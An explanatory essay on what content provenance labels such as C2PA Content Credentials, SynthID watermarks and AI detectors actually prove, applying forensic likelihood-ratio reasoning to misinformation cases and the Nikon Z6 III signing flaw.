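# What content provenance labels prove, and how to explain it to ordinary users

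## What are provenance signals, and what questions can they answer?

A provenance signal is evidence about where a media file came from or how it was made or edited. It can be machine-readable, such as a signed record inside the file or a faint pattern in the pixels, or visible, such as a logo in the corner of a picture. A provenance label presents a signal to people as an icon, a phrase like "AI-generated", or a panel that opens on a click. Camera makers, AI companies and social media platforms have begun to supply signals or labels because AI tools now produce pictures, video and speech that people struggle to tell from recordings. Each signal supports only a narrow conclusion, but people can easily infer more from it.

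### A flood photograph with the wrong year

On 8 March 2024 Antara Foto, part of Indonesia's state news agency, took a drone photograph of a flooded residential district of Padang, in West Sumatra. Reuters published it three days later in a report on floods and landslides that killed 26 people. Other floods struck Indonesia in late 2025. In *Mainstream media shares old photo as scenes of recent flood in Indonesia*, Munmun found that news outlets in Bangladesh, India and Kyrgyzstan had used the photograph in their reports without telling readers that it showed an earlier flood. One outlet ran it with a story about Papua, at the other end of the country.

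There is no sign that the original carried a signed record, but suppose that it had. The drone's camera attaches a Content Credential, a signed statement of origin in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body. In December 2025 somebody posts the unaltered file with the caption "Sumatra, December 2025". The platform checks the record, finds it valid, and correctly labels the picture "Captured with a camera", even though the caption is false.

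This example raises three separate questions. Integrity is whether the file has changed since it was signed, and it has not. Origin is how the file was made, and here a camera recorded a real scene. Truth is whether the claim the post uses the picture to support is correct, and it is not, because the water had drained away more than a year before the post.

Better cryptography would not close this gap, because the falsehood is in the caption. Reuters used the file with a true caption in 2024 and the imaginary poster uses the same file with a false one in 2025, so any check that examines only the file must return the same answer both times. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is accurate. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, makes the same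 point about provenance data that has passed every check.

The signed record can still help because it may include a trusted timestamp, which establishes that this exact file existed at a given moment (C2PA, 2025). A reader who opens the panel, sees "March 2024" and looks back at the caption can catch the error. Sometimes a date is enough. Fact-checkers whose work appeared in Dawn never established where a picture of supposed victims of Pakistan's 2025 Punjab floods came from, but they found that a media outlet had shared it in 2020, so it couldn't show those floods. In both cases, a person has to compare the date with the claim, which they can't do with a one-line label about cameras because it gives no date.

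Flash floods hit the border region of Nepal and China on 26 August 2026. A day later, in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, Nicholas examined posts on Facebook, YouTube and X. Some content was AI-generated, including a before-and-after image of a ruined town. Some was real footage of other disasters, a 2021 landslide in Atami, Japan, and a 2025 mudslide in Dharali, India. One Facebook post used a genuine video of the Nepal disaster to claim that HAARP, an atmospheric research station in Alaska, had caused it. An accurate "AI-generated" label can show that the image of the ruined town is fake, but it can't show that the Atami and Dharali clips come from other disasters. Even a signed record with the right place and date wouldn't disprove the HAARP claim.

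It is also a mistake to treat a broken record or an AI origin as proof that content is false. If somebody crops the Padang photograph in software that does not support Content Credentials, the file no longer matches its record, but the crop does not change whether the flood happened. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that people can fabricate harmful lies without AI, and that an AI system can produce accurate teaching material. It also calls the race to separate AI-made from human-made content a lost cause, because people will soon be unable to see the difference, and recommends teaching them to evaluate what a message claims instead. That goes too far, because the checks that exposed the Nepal images did not depend on anyone's eyesight, and because origin sometimes determines whether a claim is true. If a post presents a picture as a photograph of a wrecked town, and no camera took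 it, the post is false even if the town was wrecked.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "authentic". C2PA's explainer uses it to mean integrity, which is when software can verify that facts have not been tampered with. Young and colleagues use it to mean origin, which is when a capture device recorded the media from real life. A reader who sees the word under a flood photograph may well think it means the caption is correct.

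### Who makes the statement, and whom the user must trust

Every label is based on a statement by a person, company or piece of software. Six kinds of source are in common use, and users have to trust quite different parties depending on the source.

Signed metadata is the most detailed provenance signal. Metadata is information that travels with a file, like the date and camera model that a phone writes into a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. Under the C2PA standard, a tool gathers its statements about the file into a block called a manifest and signs it. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares this to a tamper-evident packet, because software can detect whether the packet or the picture has changed since the signing. The statements, which C2PA calls assertions, might be that a camera captured the picture, that an AI tool generated it, or that an editor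 cropped it. They come from the signer, or from others who want the record to attribute a statement to them. The signer is typically a device or program, since the core standard leaves the identity of people to optional extensions. The user therefore has to trust the signer to have recorded the facts correctly, and to trust C2PA, whose trust list separates recognized signers from unknown ones. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, a guide it wrote with its British counterpart, offers the analogy of a notary, who confirms who signed a document and when. The analogy is good as long as one remembers that a notarized statement can still be false.

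An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. An encoder changes the pixels or sound too slightly for a person to notice, and a matching decoder looks for those changes later. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. OpenAI now adds SynthID to its images alongside C2PA metadata because, it explains, the metadata can hold more detail and the watermark can survive a screenshot. Editing distorts the hidden marks described in the Canadian guide, while the marks C2PA describes survive such handling. Young and colleagues call the first kind fragile and the second robust. A fragile watermark tests whether the content has been altered, and a robust one, the kind AI companies use on their output, is evidence of where the content came from.

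Such a watermark is in effect a claim by the company that runs the encoder that its tool made or edited the content. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells users that the SynthID check in its Gemini app concerns only Google's own models. The public checker announced in October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) covers Google's tools and those of its industry partners. Such a checker can therefore show whether one of a known group of tools was involved, which is a narrower question than whether AI was involved. The user must trust the company to mark its output and report the result honestly, and trust that outsiders cannot write the same pattern. A watermark holds little data, but it can hold a reference number that leads back to a full C2PA manifest after the file has lost its own copy.

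Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the picture or sound and looks for the same or a similar code in a database. A hard hash finds only exact copies. A soft hash also finds copies that somebody has compressed or slightly edited, much as a music app can name a song from a short sample. Companies already use fingerprinting to find copyrighted video and known images of child abuse. A match is a claim by whoever keeps the database that the file resembles an item in it. The user has to trust that the resemblance is more than chance and that the database entry is correct. For the Padang photograph, fingerprinting would have been the most useful signal, because a match to the Reuters original would have provided the original date and caption. Munmun found the source with a reverse image search, which also compares a picture with a collection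 of earlier ones.

An AI detector is a model that estimates from the content alone whether AI produced it. It doesn't rely on an embedded mark or on a statement from anyone who was present when the file was made. The user gets an inference by the detector's developer, and must trust that the developer tested the model on material like the file in question. Everyday language doesn't clearly separate detectors from tools that read watermarks. Nicholas credits "AI detection software" with identifying the before-and-after images from Nepal, but the software was OpenAI's checker, which found a SynthID watermark. A mark that a company planted on purpose is a very different kind of evidence from a guess based on how the pixels look. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, puts both under "synthetic content detection". That grouping is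 reasonable for engineers but doesn't much help people decide how far to believe a result.

The uploader's own disclosure is technically the simplest source. A platform asks whether AI made the video, and the person posting it ticks a box if it did. Draft rules that India's government proposed in 2025 would have required large platforms to ask this question and check the answer by technical means. Without such a check, the user relies on the uploader alone. Uploaders who want to deceive will leave the box empty, and an honest one sharing someone else's clip may not know whether AI made it.

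Visible marks are logos or words in the picture itself, or an audible notice in a recording. People can notice them without any tool, so they are useful for honest disclosure. But a visible mark is just part of the image. OpenAI tells users that they can get one by asking for it in the prompt, and that it is separate from the machine-readable signals in the same file. Viewers have to trust whoever added the mark, and often cannot find out who that was. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that people who take such a mark at face value may not go on to look at the stronger evidence.

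Most people see only a platform's summary of these signals. Meta labeled one of the Nepal posts "AI content", which could be based on a manifest, a watermark, a detector's estimate or a ticked box. Users therefore have to trust the platform too, and they can't tell from the label which other party it relied on.

### Over-trust, under-trust and calibrated trust

Over-trust is believing more about a file or a post than the evidence supports. A reader over-trusts the Padang picture if they see "Captured with a camera" and conclude that it shows the 2025 floods. NIST warns that genuine content that passes technical checks can create a false sense of trust once somebody takes it out of context. An accurate label can make this worse, because a reader who was questioning the picture may stop.

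Under-trust is believing less than the evidence supports. For example, a viewer might dismiss a video of the flood filmed by a villager in Nepal because it has no Content Credential, when the villager's old phone could not sign anything. C2PA's own advice on this is not quite consistent. Its explainer answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust such media, and adds that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has credentials. The deployment guidance of July 2026 says to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That is sensible advice if it means looking for other evidence, but bad advice if people hear it as "probably fake". The guidance also groups two different situations, since an invalid credential means that a check has failed, whereas a missing one may mean only that the camera never made one or that a website removed it.

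The aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the signal supports. Young and colleagues similarly write that expectations must match the protection these methods give. For the flood photograph, calibrated trust means strong confidence that the file is unchanged, as much confidence in the camera origin as one has in the signer, and no extra confidence in the caption. A campaign that only persuaded people to trust labels more would not help the villager's viewer and would leave the reader of the Padang post worse off.

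Courts faced this problem long before digital labels existed. A forensic examiner compares a shoe print from a burglary with a suspect's shoe, and knows how close the match is and roughly how many other shoes would match as well. The jurors could not make that comparison themselves, but they must decide what follows from it. If the suspect lives in the burgled house, even a perfect match means little, since the print would be there anyway. Jurors can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the burglary from a correct finding about the shoe, just as readers can draw the wrong conclusion about the flood from a label that correctly identifies the camera. Forensic scientists have argued for decades over how examiners should word their findings. Many favor starting from a number called the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than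 if its rival is.

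## How can the strength of a signal be measured?

If a checker finds a watermark in a picture, the probability that AI made the picture depends on how well the checker works and how common AI pictures are where a reader found it. Bayes' theorem combines these two factors. Forensic scientists like to write the theorem in a form that keeps the factors separate, because the examiner knows about the test and the court knows about the rest of the case.

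### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If AI made 20% of the pictures in a collection, the odds that it made a randomly chosen one are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%.

Let A stand for "AI made this picture", N for "AI did not make it", and E for the evidence, such as a watermark hit. P(E | A) means the probability of E if A is true. There are two ways to write the probability that A and E are both true. It is P(A) × P(E | A), and it is also P(E) × P(A | E). Setting these equal and rearranging gives:

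P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E)

The same equation holds with N in place of A. Dividing one by the other removes P(E), which leaves:

P(A | E) / P(N | E) = [P(A) / P(N)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | N)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the evidence. They start from the base rate, which is how common AI pictures are among comparable ones, and are adjusted for whatever else the reader knows. A likelihood ratio above 1 supports A, a ratio below 1 supports N, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

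Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, use this equation to divide responsibility in a trial. The court assesses the odds before and after the scientist's evidence, because it has heard all the other evidence, and the scientist assesses the likelihood ratio. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a paper on matching spent cartridges, adds two practical advantages of the ratio. It does not depend on how common true matches are, and one can calculate it for every outcome, including "inconclusive".

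The statistician I. J. Good gave a short argument that if the strength of evidence depends only on its probability under each of two hypotheses, it must depend only on the ratio of those probabilities. Adding an irrelevant fact to the evidence, such as a fair coin landing heads, halves both probabilities but leaves the evidence just as strong as before. A measure of strength must therefore stay the same when both probabilities halve, and only measures based on the ratio do.

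### The prosecutor's fallacy and the defense attorney's fallacy

*Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) describes how an experienced prosecutor reasoned about a suspect who shares the criminal's blood type. If 10% of people have that blood type, the prosecutor argued, an innocent suspect has a 10% chance of matching, so this suspect is 90% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann named this the prosecutor's fallacy, which is mistaking the probability of the evidence given innocence for the probability of innocence given the evidence.

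Their counterexample assumes that all lawyers own a briefcase and that one person in ten does. By the prosecutor's logic, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, which is absurd because most people with briefcases have other jobs. A matching blood type doesn't by itself make guilt 90% likely either. If the other evidence gives a 20% chance of guilt, the prior odds are 0.25, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10, and the posterior odds are 2.5, which makes guilt 71% likely. If the other evidence were weaker, that probability would be lower.

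The opposite mistake is the defense attorney's fallacy. In one of Thompson and Schumann's test cases, a murderer with a knife wound leaves blood of a type found in one person in 100. A detective sees a bandage on one of the victim's neighbors and puts the chance that he is the killer at 10%. The neighbor has the rare blood type. The defense argues that about 2,000 people in this city of 200,000 have it too, so the match means little. But hardly any of those 2,000 people were suspects, and the match should raise the detective's estimate from 10% to 92%. When Thompson and Schumann showed both fallacious arguments to 73 students, 50 accepted the defense version as correct and 21 accepted the prosecution's.

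Wording the same statistic differently can also encourage one mistake or the other. In another experiment, 16 of 72 students put guilt at exactly 98% after reading that an innocent person had only a 2% chance of matching. Only 3 of 72 did so after reading that 2% of people, or 20,000 in a city of a million, would match.

The best-known legal example is People v. Collins, a California robbery case. A witness described a black man with a beard and mustache and a white woman with a blond ponytail, who fled in a yellow car. The prosecutor suggested a frequency for each trait, such as one in 10 for a yellow car and one in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. He multiplied these to get one in 12 million and invited the jury to treat that as the chance that the defendants were innocent. The Supreme Court of California overturned the conviction in 1968. It calculated that, even on the prosecutor's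 own figures, there was a more than 40% chance that another couple who could have committed the robbery also fitted the description.

The court also objected to multiplying the probabilities, because that is valid only for independent traits, and men with beards often have mustaches too. Provenance signals raise the same problem. If a picture lacks both a company's watermark and that company's signed metadata, the two absences are not separate reasons to think AI was not involved, because pictures from most other AI tools would also lack both.

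Readers can easily commit both fallacies with labels. Suppose a tool flags 1% of non-AI pictures by mistake. A reader who concludes that a flagged picture is 99% certain to be AI has committed the prosecutor's fallacy, confusing the share of non-AI pictures that are flagged with the share of flagged pictures that are not AI. A reader who ignores the flag because plenty of real photos trigger it has committed the defense attorney's fallacy. On a platform with a billion real photographs, the tool would produce ten million false alarms, but a flag is still far more likely on an AI picture than on a photograph, so ignoring it discards useful information.

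### A watermark check, worked through

The following numbers are made up for illustration. An AI company runs a tool that checks images for the company's watermark. The tool finds the mark in 95% of the images the company's AI produced and falsely reports it in 1% of all other images. The company's AI produces 40% of all AI images, and the rest come from tools that do not use the mark.

An AI-made image can produce a hit in two ways. It may come from the company and carry a readable mark, with probability 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, or it may come from another AI tool and cause a false alarm, with probability 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006. The total probability of a hit is 0.386. If the image is not AI-made, the probability of a hit is 0.01. The likelihood ratio for a hit is therefore 0.386 / 0.01, or about 39.

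How sure should a reader be after a hit? Suppose first that 2% of the images in the reader's feed are AI-made. For 10,000 such images, the expected results are:

| Where the image came from | Images | Watermark found | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's AI | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Another AI tool | 120 | about 1 | about 119 |
| Not AI | 9,800 | 98 | 9,702 |

The tool flags about 175 images, of which about 77, or 44%, are AI-made. The equation gives the same answer, since prior odds of 2 to 98 multiplied by 39 give posterior odds of roughly 0.8. If the reader is instead looking at an account where half the images are AI-made, the prior odds are 1, the posterior odds are 39, and the probability that a flagged image is AI-made is 97.5%. With the same tool and the same error rates, a flagged picture is probably not AI-made in the first feed but almost certainly is in the second.

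These figures also show how large an error each fallacy causes. In the feed with few AI images, the evidence supports 44%. A reader who concludes "99% certain" is more than doubling that figure, while one who ignores the flag stays at 2%.

"Nothing found" is much weaker evidence. The probability of that result is 1 − 0.386 = 0.614 for an AI image and 0.99 for any other image, so the ratio is about 0.62. If half the images are AI-made, finding nothing lowers the probability that an image is AI-made only from 50% to 38%. The evidence is weak mainly because most AI images in the example never had the mark; the decoder misses just one in twenty of the company's own images. If the company and its partners produced 90% of AI images and the error rates stayed the same, finding nothing would lower the probability from 50% to about 13%.

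The same clean result is strong evidence for the narrower claim that this company's AI did not make the image. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05. In the feed where half the images are AI-made, the company's AI made 20% of them, and a clean result lowers the chance that it made a particular image to about 1%. After a clean check, the company can therefore reasonably tell users that its own AI probably did not make the image, but it may not be reasonable to say the same of AI in general.

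### Why errors put a ceiling on the ratio

DNA experts sometimes testify that a chance match would occur in only one person in a billion. The likelihood ratio of the jury's evidence is lower than a billion, because the jury has only a laboratory's report of a match, and a laboratory can swap two tubes, contaminate a sample or misread a result.

So there are two ways to get a report of a match when the suspect is not the source. Let c be the probability of a chance match, and e the probability that the laboratory reports a match between samples that differ. Assuming that the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio is:

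1 / [c + e × (1 − c)]

With c at one in a billion and e at one in 1,000, this comes to just under 1,000. Chemistry that reduced the chance of coincidence to one in a trillion would barely change the ratio, while halving the laboratory's error rate would double it. Laboratory error matters most when there is little other evidence. Suppose the police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, and everything else they know puts the odds that the suspect is the source at 1 to 1,000. Without laboratory error, the match would raise the odds to a million to one in favor. With an error rate of one in 1,000, it would raise them only to about even.

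Such errors happen. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, although eleven witnesses said he was in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA completely from the rapist's, and the mixture looked like Durham's. He left prison in 1997 after new tests excluded him.

The gap is even wider for digital signatures. A camera or program signs a file with a secret number called a private key. By standard estimates, forging a signature without the key would take about 2^128 steps, a 39-digit number. But anyone who steals the key can sign whatever they like. An attacker might also trick the device into signing a picture it didn't take, or persuade the organization that vouches for keys to vouch for the wrong one. Suppose, again for illustration, that one in 10,000 of the fakes people pass off as a certain camera's photographs has a valid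 signature for one of these reasons. The ratio in favor of "this camera took the picture" then cannot exceed 10,000, and stronger cryptography would not raise that limit. How much a signature proves therefore depends on how well the manufacturer protects its keys and devices.

### A ratio for one question does not answer another

A likelihood ratio always compares two particular hypotheses, so an expert can give a correct ratio for a question that is not the one the court has to decide. To keep such questions apart, Cook, Evett and colleagues proposed a "hierarchy of propositions" in 1998. Their version had three levels, called source, activity and offense, and forensic scientists later added a sub-source level for DNA. Gill, Hicks and colleagues, in *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*, explain the levels through questions like these:

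- Sub-source: did the DNA come from the defendant?
- Source: did the blood come from the defendant?
- Activity: did the defendant stab the victim?
- Offense: did the defendant murder the victim?

Gill and colleagues insist that an expert cannot carry the value of the evidence from one level up to the next. They imagine a woman accused of drug trafficking after airport staff find a package in her handbag. She agrees that the bag is hers but denies touching the package. A very high ratio for the presence of her DNA on the package does little to settle the dispute, because the DNA could have rubbed off from the inside of her bag. The court needs to know how probable the findings are if she handled the package, and how probable they are if somebody else put it in her bag. Gill and colleagues cite two miscarriages of justice, the Jama and Adam Scott cases, in which people made this mistake with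 a DNA result.

Gill and colleagues wrote about biological evidence, and the comparison with provenance labels is my own. Questions of integrity and origin resemble the lower levels, and questions of truth resemble the offense level.

The photograph of the 2024 Padang flood carries the caption "Sumatra, December 2025". A valid camera signature might have a ratio in the thousands for whether a camera took the picture, but its ratio for which flood the picture shows is 1, because a camera would have taken the picture in either case. A trusted timestamp from March 2024 has a ratio of practically zero for the caption being true.

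A camera label can be evidence that a caption is true when the likely alternative is an AI fake. If half of all false flood posts used AI images and half used old photographs, all true posts used photographs, and signatures were equally common on old and new photographs, a camera signature would be twice as likely on a true post as on a false one. That ratio of 2 gives the caption some support. A reader who had a ratio in the thousands for the image's origin and applied it to the caption would be making the mistake Gill and colleagues warn about.

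The comparison is not exact, because a DNA mismatch counts against a charge, while a failed integrity check doesn't necessarily count against a caption. The hierarchy also helps separate the question of what was in front of the camera from the questions of origin and truth. This question is easy to overlook, and it is closest to the activity level. If somebody photographs a screen showing an AI image of a flood, "a camera took this" is correct, even though the camera was never at a flood.

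### Can an expert supply the ratio for somebody else?

In court, the scientist provides the likelihood ratio and the jury provides the odds. Lund and Iyer, statisticians at NIST, argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) that Bayes' theorem does not justify this division. They point out that the theorem describes how one person should update their own beliefs using their own likelihood ratio. An expert's ratio depends on the expert's judgments, so it does not follow that a juror should multiply their odds by it.

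One such judgment is which scenarios to consider. "Not guilty" usually covers many possible stories, and the probability of the evidence under "not guilty" is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is. The expert cannot know what weights a juror would choose. The watermark example also depends on weights, because it assumes that 40% of AI images come from the company. Someone who studies propaganda accounts might believe the figure for those accounts is only 5%, because propagandists prefer tools that leave no mark. The ratio for a hit then falls from 39 to less than 6, so 39 is the wrong number for this person even though the company measured its tool correctly.

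The choice of statistical model is also a judgment. In Lund and Iyer's example, an examiner compares glass fragments from a suspect's clothes with a broken window by measuring how strongly the glass bends light. To judge how rare a match is, the examiner needs to know how this property varies among windows in general. Many curves acceptably fit the available data on 2,269 pieces of glass, and the ratio depends on which curve the examiner uses. Lund and Iyer want experts to report the range of ratios that all reasonable models would produce, and to state clearly what counts as reasonable.

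Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call this a straw man. They write that nobody has ever told jurors to adopt an expert's ratio as their own. The expert explains the ratio and answers questions about it under cross-examination, and the jury then accepts, rejects or adapts it. They also deny that there is a "true" ratio from which the expert's could deviate, because a ratio describes what somebody knows. Both sides think that experts should disclose their assumptions and test how much the result depends on them, but they disagree about whether the likelihood ratio is the right summary of evidence or one option among several.

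Forensic institutions have largely sided with defenders of the likelihood ratio. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among its supporters. In June 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published the interpretation part of *Forensic sciences* (2025), and *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* says the method in that part is based on Bayes' theorem. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) calls the likelihood-ratio framework the logically correct one.

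Experts can judge ratios poorly even when the method has official support. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of face photographs for which most examiners chose "strong support" for the view that they showed the same person. The calculated ratio was about 27, but the European network's scale uses a similar phrase for ratios of 10,000 to a million.

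Lund and Iyer's worry is more serious for provenance labels than it is in court. Gittelson and colleagues rest their defense on explanation and cross-examination, and a person scrolling through a feed gets neither. If a platform displayed "39 times more likely to be AI", most people would have no way to discover or replace the 40% assumption. The label would also be wrong. A hit is 39 times more likely on an AI image than on other images, but that doesn't mean the image is 39 times more likely to be AI than not. Hicks and colleagues teach experts to catch this mistake by checking that their sentence is about the findings and that "if" or "given" introduces the hypothesis.

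Often nobody knows the error rates well enough to calculate a ratio. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, found no false SynthID hits in 200 real images, which is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 1.83%. That rate would lower the ratio in the worked example to about 21, while a rate of one in 10,000 would raise it to about 3,800. At a base rate of 2%, the probability after a hit would be 30% with the lower ratio and 99% with the higher one. Reporting that range would be honest, but it would be little help to a reader who wants to know whether a picture is AI-made. More testing can narrow the range, as long as the test images resemble the ones people will check.

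Signal strength is harder to measure when people try to evade detection, because the error rate then depends partly on what they do. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) warns that attackers adjust their output to get past detectors, and recommends testing against such attackers. In the watermark example, suppose people strip the mark from half of the company's images before posting them. A clean result would then lower a 50% probability only to 45%, and tests on freshly generated images would not reveal the change.

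Forgery would do more damage. Suppose somebody learns to add the watermark to real photographs, and a genuine photograph of a politician taking a bribe appears online. The politician's allies could repost it with the watermark added and cite the hit as proof that the photograph is fake. The tool's 1% false alarm rate comes from photographs that nobody had a reason to tamper with. For this photograph, the chance of a false hit might be close to 100%, in which case the hit would be no evidence that AI made it. Even without numbers, a journalist can ask the two questions behind the ratio: how likely this hit would be if AI had made the picture, and how likely it would be if the picture were real and somebody wanted to discredit it.

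## What does a valid Content Credential prove?

A Content Credential has three parts: the signer's assertions about the file, a claim that lists them, and a claim signature, which digitally signs the claim. C2PA defines 20 standard assertions and requires two of them in every credential. One records actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other holds a hash of the file. A program called a validator checks the credential and reports the result to a reader or a platform.

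### Checking a credential, step by step

The validator first looks for the manifest, which is usually inside the file. Each tool that handles a picture can add its own manifest, so there may be several, and the validator starts with the newest. Finding a manifest shows only that somebody attached a record. If the validator finds none, the file's origin is unknown, although a watermark can sometimes lead to a stored copy of a lost manifest.

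Next the validator checks the signature. The manifest includes a certificate with a public key, which anyone can use to test whether the signer's private key produced the signature. The claim contains a hash of each assertion, so the validator can also check whether anyone has changed an assertion since signing. Passing both checks shows that whoever holds the private key signed these exact statements, but not who that is, because anyone can make a certificate with the name "Reuters" on it.

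The third step is to compare the certificate with C2PA's trust list. The list contains certificate authorities, organizations that examine applicants and issue certificates, as similar authorities do for secure websites. Goedecke, a software blogger, counted only 26 certificates on it. If the signer's certificate traces back to an authority on the list, that authority has vouched that the key belongs to a particular company's camera or program, but it has not vouched for the person using that camera or program.

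Finally, the validator computes the hash of the file and compares it with the signed one. Until this check, the record could have come from a different picture. A match shows that the bytes covered by the hash haven't changed since signing. The signer can leave some bytes out of the hash, often the ones that hold the location, and those can change without causing a mismatch. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but it may only be that a website shrank the picture.

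docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, a documentation page for an open-source validation library, lists three possible results of these steps: Invalid, Valid and Trusted. A manifest is Valid if its structure is sound and the cryptographic checks succeed, and Trusted only if the certificate also leads back to a trust list. The homemade "Reuters" certificate could therefore produce a Valid result. People who call a credential valid usually mean Trusted, which means that this signer made these statements about this file and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since.

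A valid Content Credential does not prove that the signer created every assertion in it. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the signer may have created an assertion or only gathered it while putting the claim together. The signer can also be wrong, which is why *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls C2PA a "declarative" system.

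A valid credential also proves less about a file's earlier history than about its present state. Suppose a newspaper crops a signed camera photograph, and its editing program signs the new version. The program lists the original as a "parent ingredient", checks the original's credential, and records the outcome in the new manifest. A reader's validator can confirm that the cropped file matches the new manifest, but it can't compare that file with the camera's hash because cropping changed the bytes. The reader therefore has to rely on the editing program's statement that the picture is a crop of a camera original.

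The record may also be incomplete. C2PA accepts this, and argues that people can still trust such a file based on its latest signer. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification recommends that software declare whether its list of actions is complete. Without that declaration, a reader who sees only "cropped" cannot conclude that cropping was the only action.

### Why the signer's machine matters

An AI company that signs images on its own servers can easily get the statement "our AI made this" right, because it runs the model and keeps the signing key on machines that users can't access. A record signed by an editing program on a personal computer is much less reliable, because the computer's owner may want a false record and can alter the program or interfere with its input. A camera's owner has similar opportunities, and an offline camera can't report its condition to anyone before it signs.

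C2PA's conformance program accounts for this difference by certifying products at security levels. According to C2PA, the requirements cover the signing key, the environment that produces the record, and the protection of the content and assertions until they are signed. A certificate authority examines the product's design and current evidence of its security, then writes the level into the certificate. The level does not show what happens to a particular device later.

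Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't give high-confidence results. They want manufacturers to build in secure enclaves, isolated areas of hardware that protect the key and the signing process from the rest of the device. They also welcome a change in version 2.3 that lets an offline device carry a certificate stating its lower security. Validators can now distinguish these devices from more secure signers, but readers can't unless the label shows the difference.

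In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Google employees Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that the company's Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest that C2PA then defined. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) nonetheless includes an AI-made image with credentials that identify it as an unedited photograph from that app.

A camera that nobody has tampered with can still sign something misleading. Apple promises that its signing feature for the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, will let people verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw" (quoted in Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). That promise is suitably narrow, because the camera may have been pointed at an AI image on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check for this, which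 the company says can verify that the subject was three-dimensional. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images, and it couldn't tell a real accident from one staged by actors.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Owners requested a certificate through Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and loaded it onto the camera. About a week after the release, photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken.

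The fault was in the Nikon Z6 III's multiple exposure mode, which blends two frames into one. The camera accepted a frame from another camera that had no signing function and signed the blend as its own photograph. Horshack's test image, which bore the words "Hacked by Horshack!", passed the online checker run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes Content Credentials (PetaPixel, *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, 2025).

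Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so a test for photographs of screens would not have caught it. A real Nikon camera had signed the record with a properly issued certificate, and the picture had not changed since. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that Horshack had not cracked the cryptography. Only the camera's statement about where the picture came from was false, and device errors of this kind limit how much any signature can prove.

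The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing if their owners kept them offline. Nikon therefore decided to revoke every certificate it had issued for the function. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces the company's email to registered users, which says that credentials on their existing images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Any picture a journalist had taken of a real news event with the new function in its first week lost its credential along with the pug picture, so a revoked certificate does not prove that a picture is fake.

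Revocation works only if validators check for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the tools available in September 2025 did not do so by default. When Horshack forced them to check, his images failed validation. Nikon could not control other people's software, so Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check automatic. According to Nikon's manual, a camera that stays offline will also continue to display a revoked certificate as valid.

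### An independent security analysis

The pug was still a problem in April 2026, when it appeared as an example in a much broader critique. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification, several validators and the conformance program. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works at the US National Security Agency. Krawetz runs the site Hacker Factor and, according to Goedecke, seems to have led the campaign against C2PA. His apparent role in that campaign is a reason to check the findings, and many are easy to check because they concern what public tools display for particular files.

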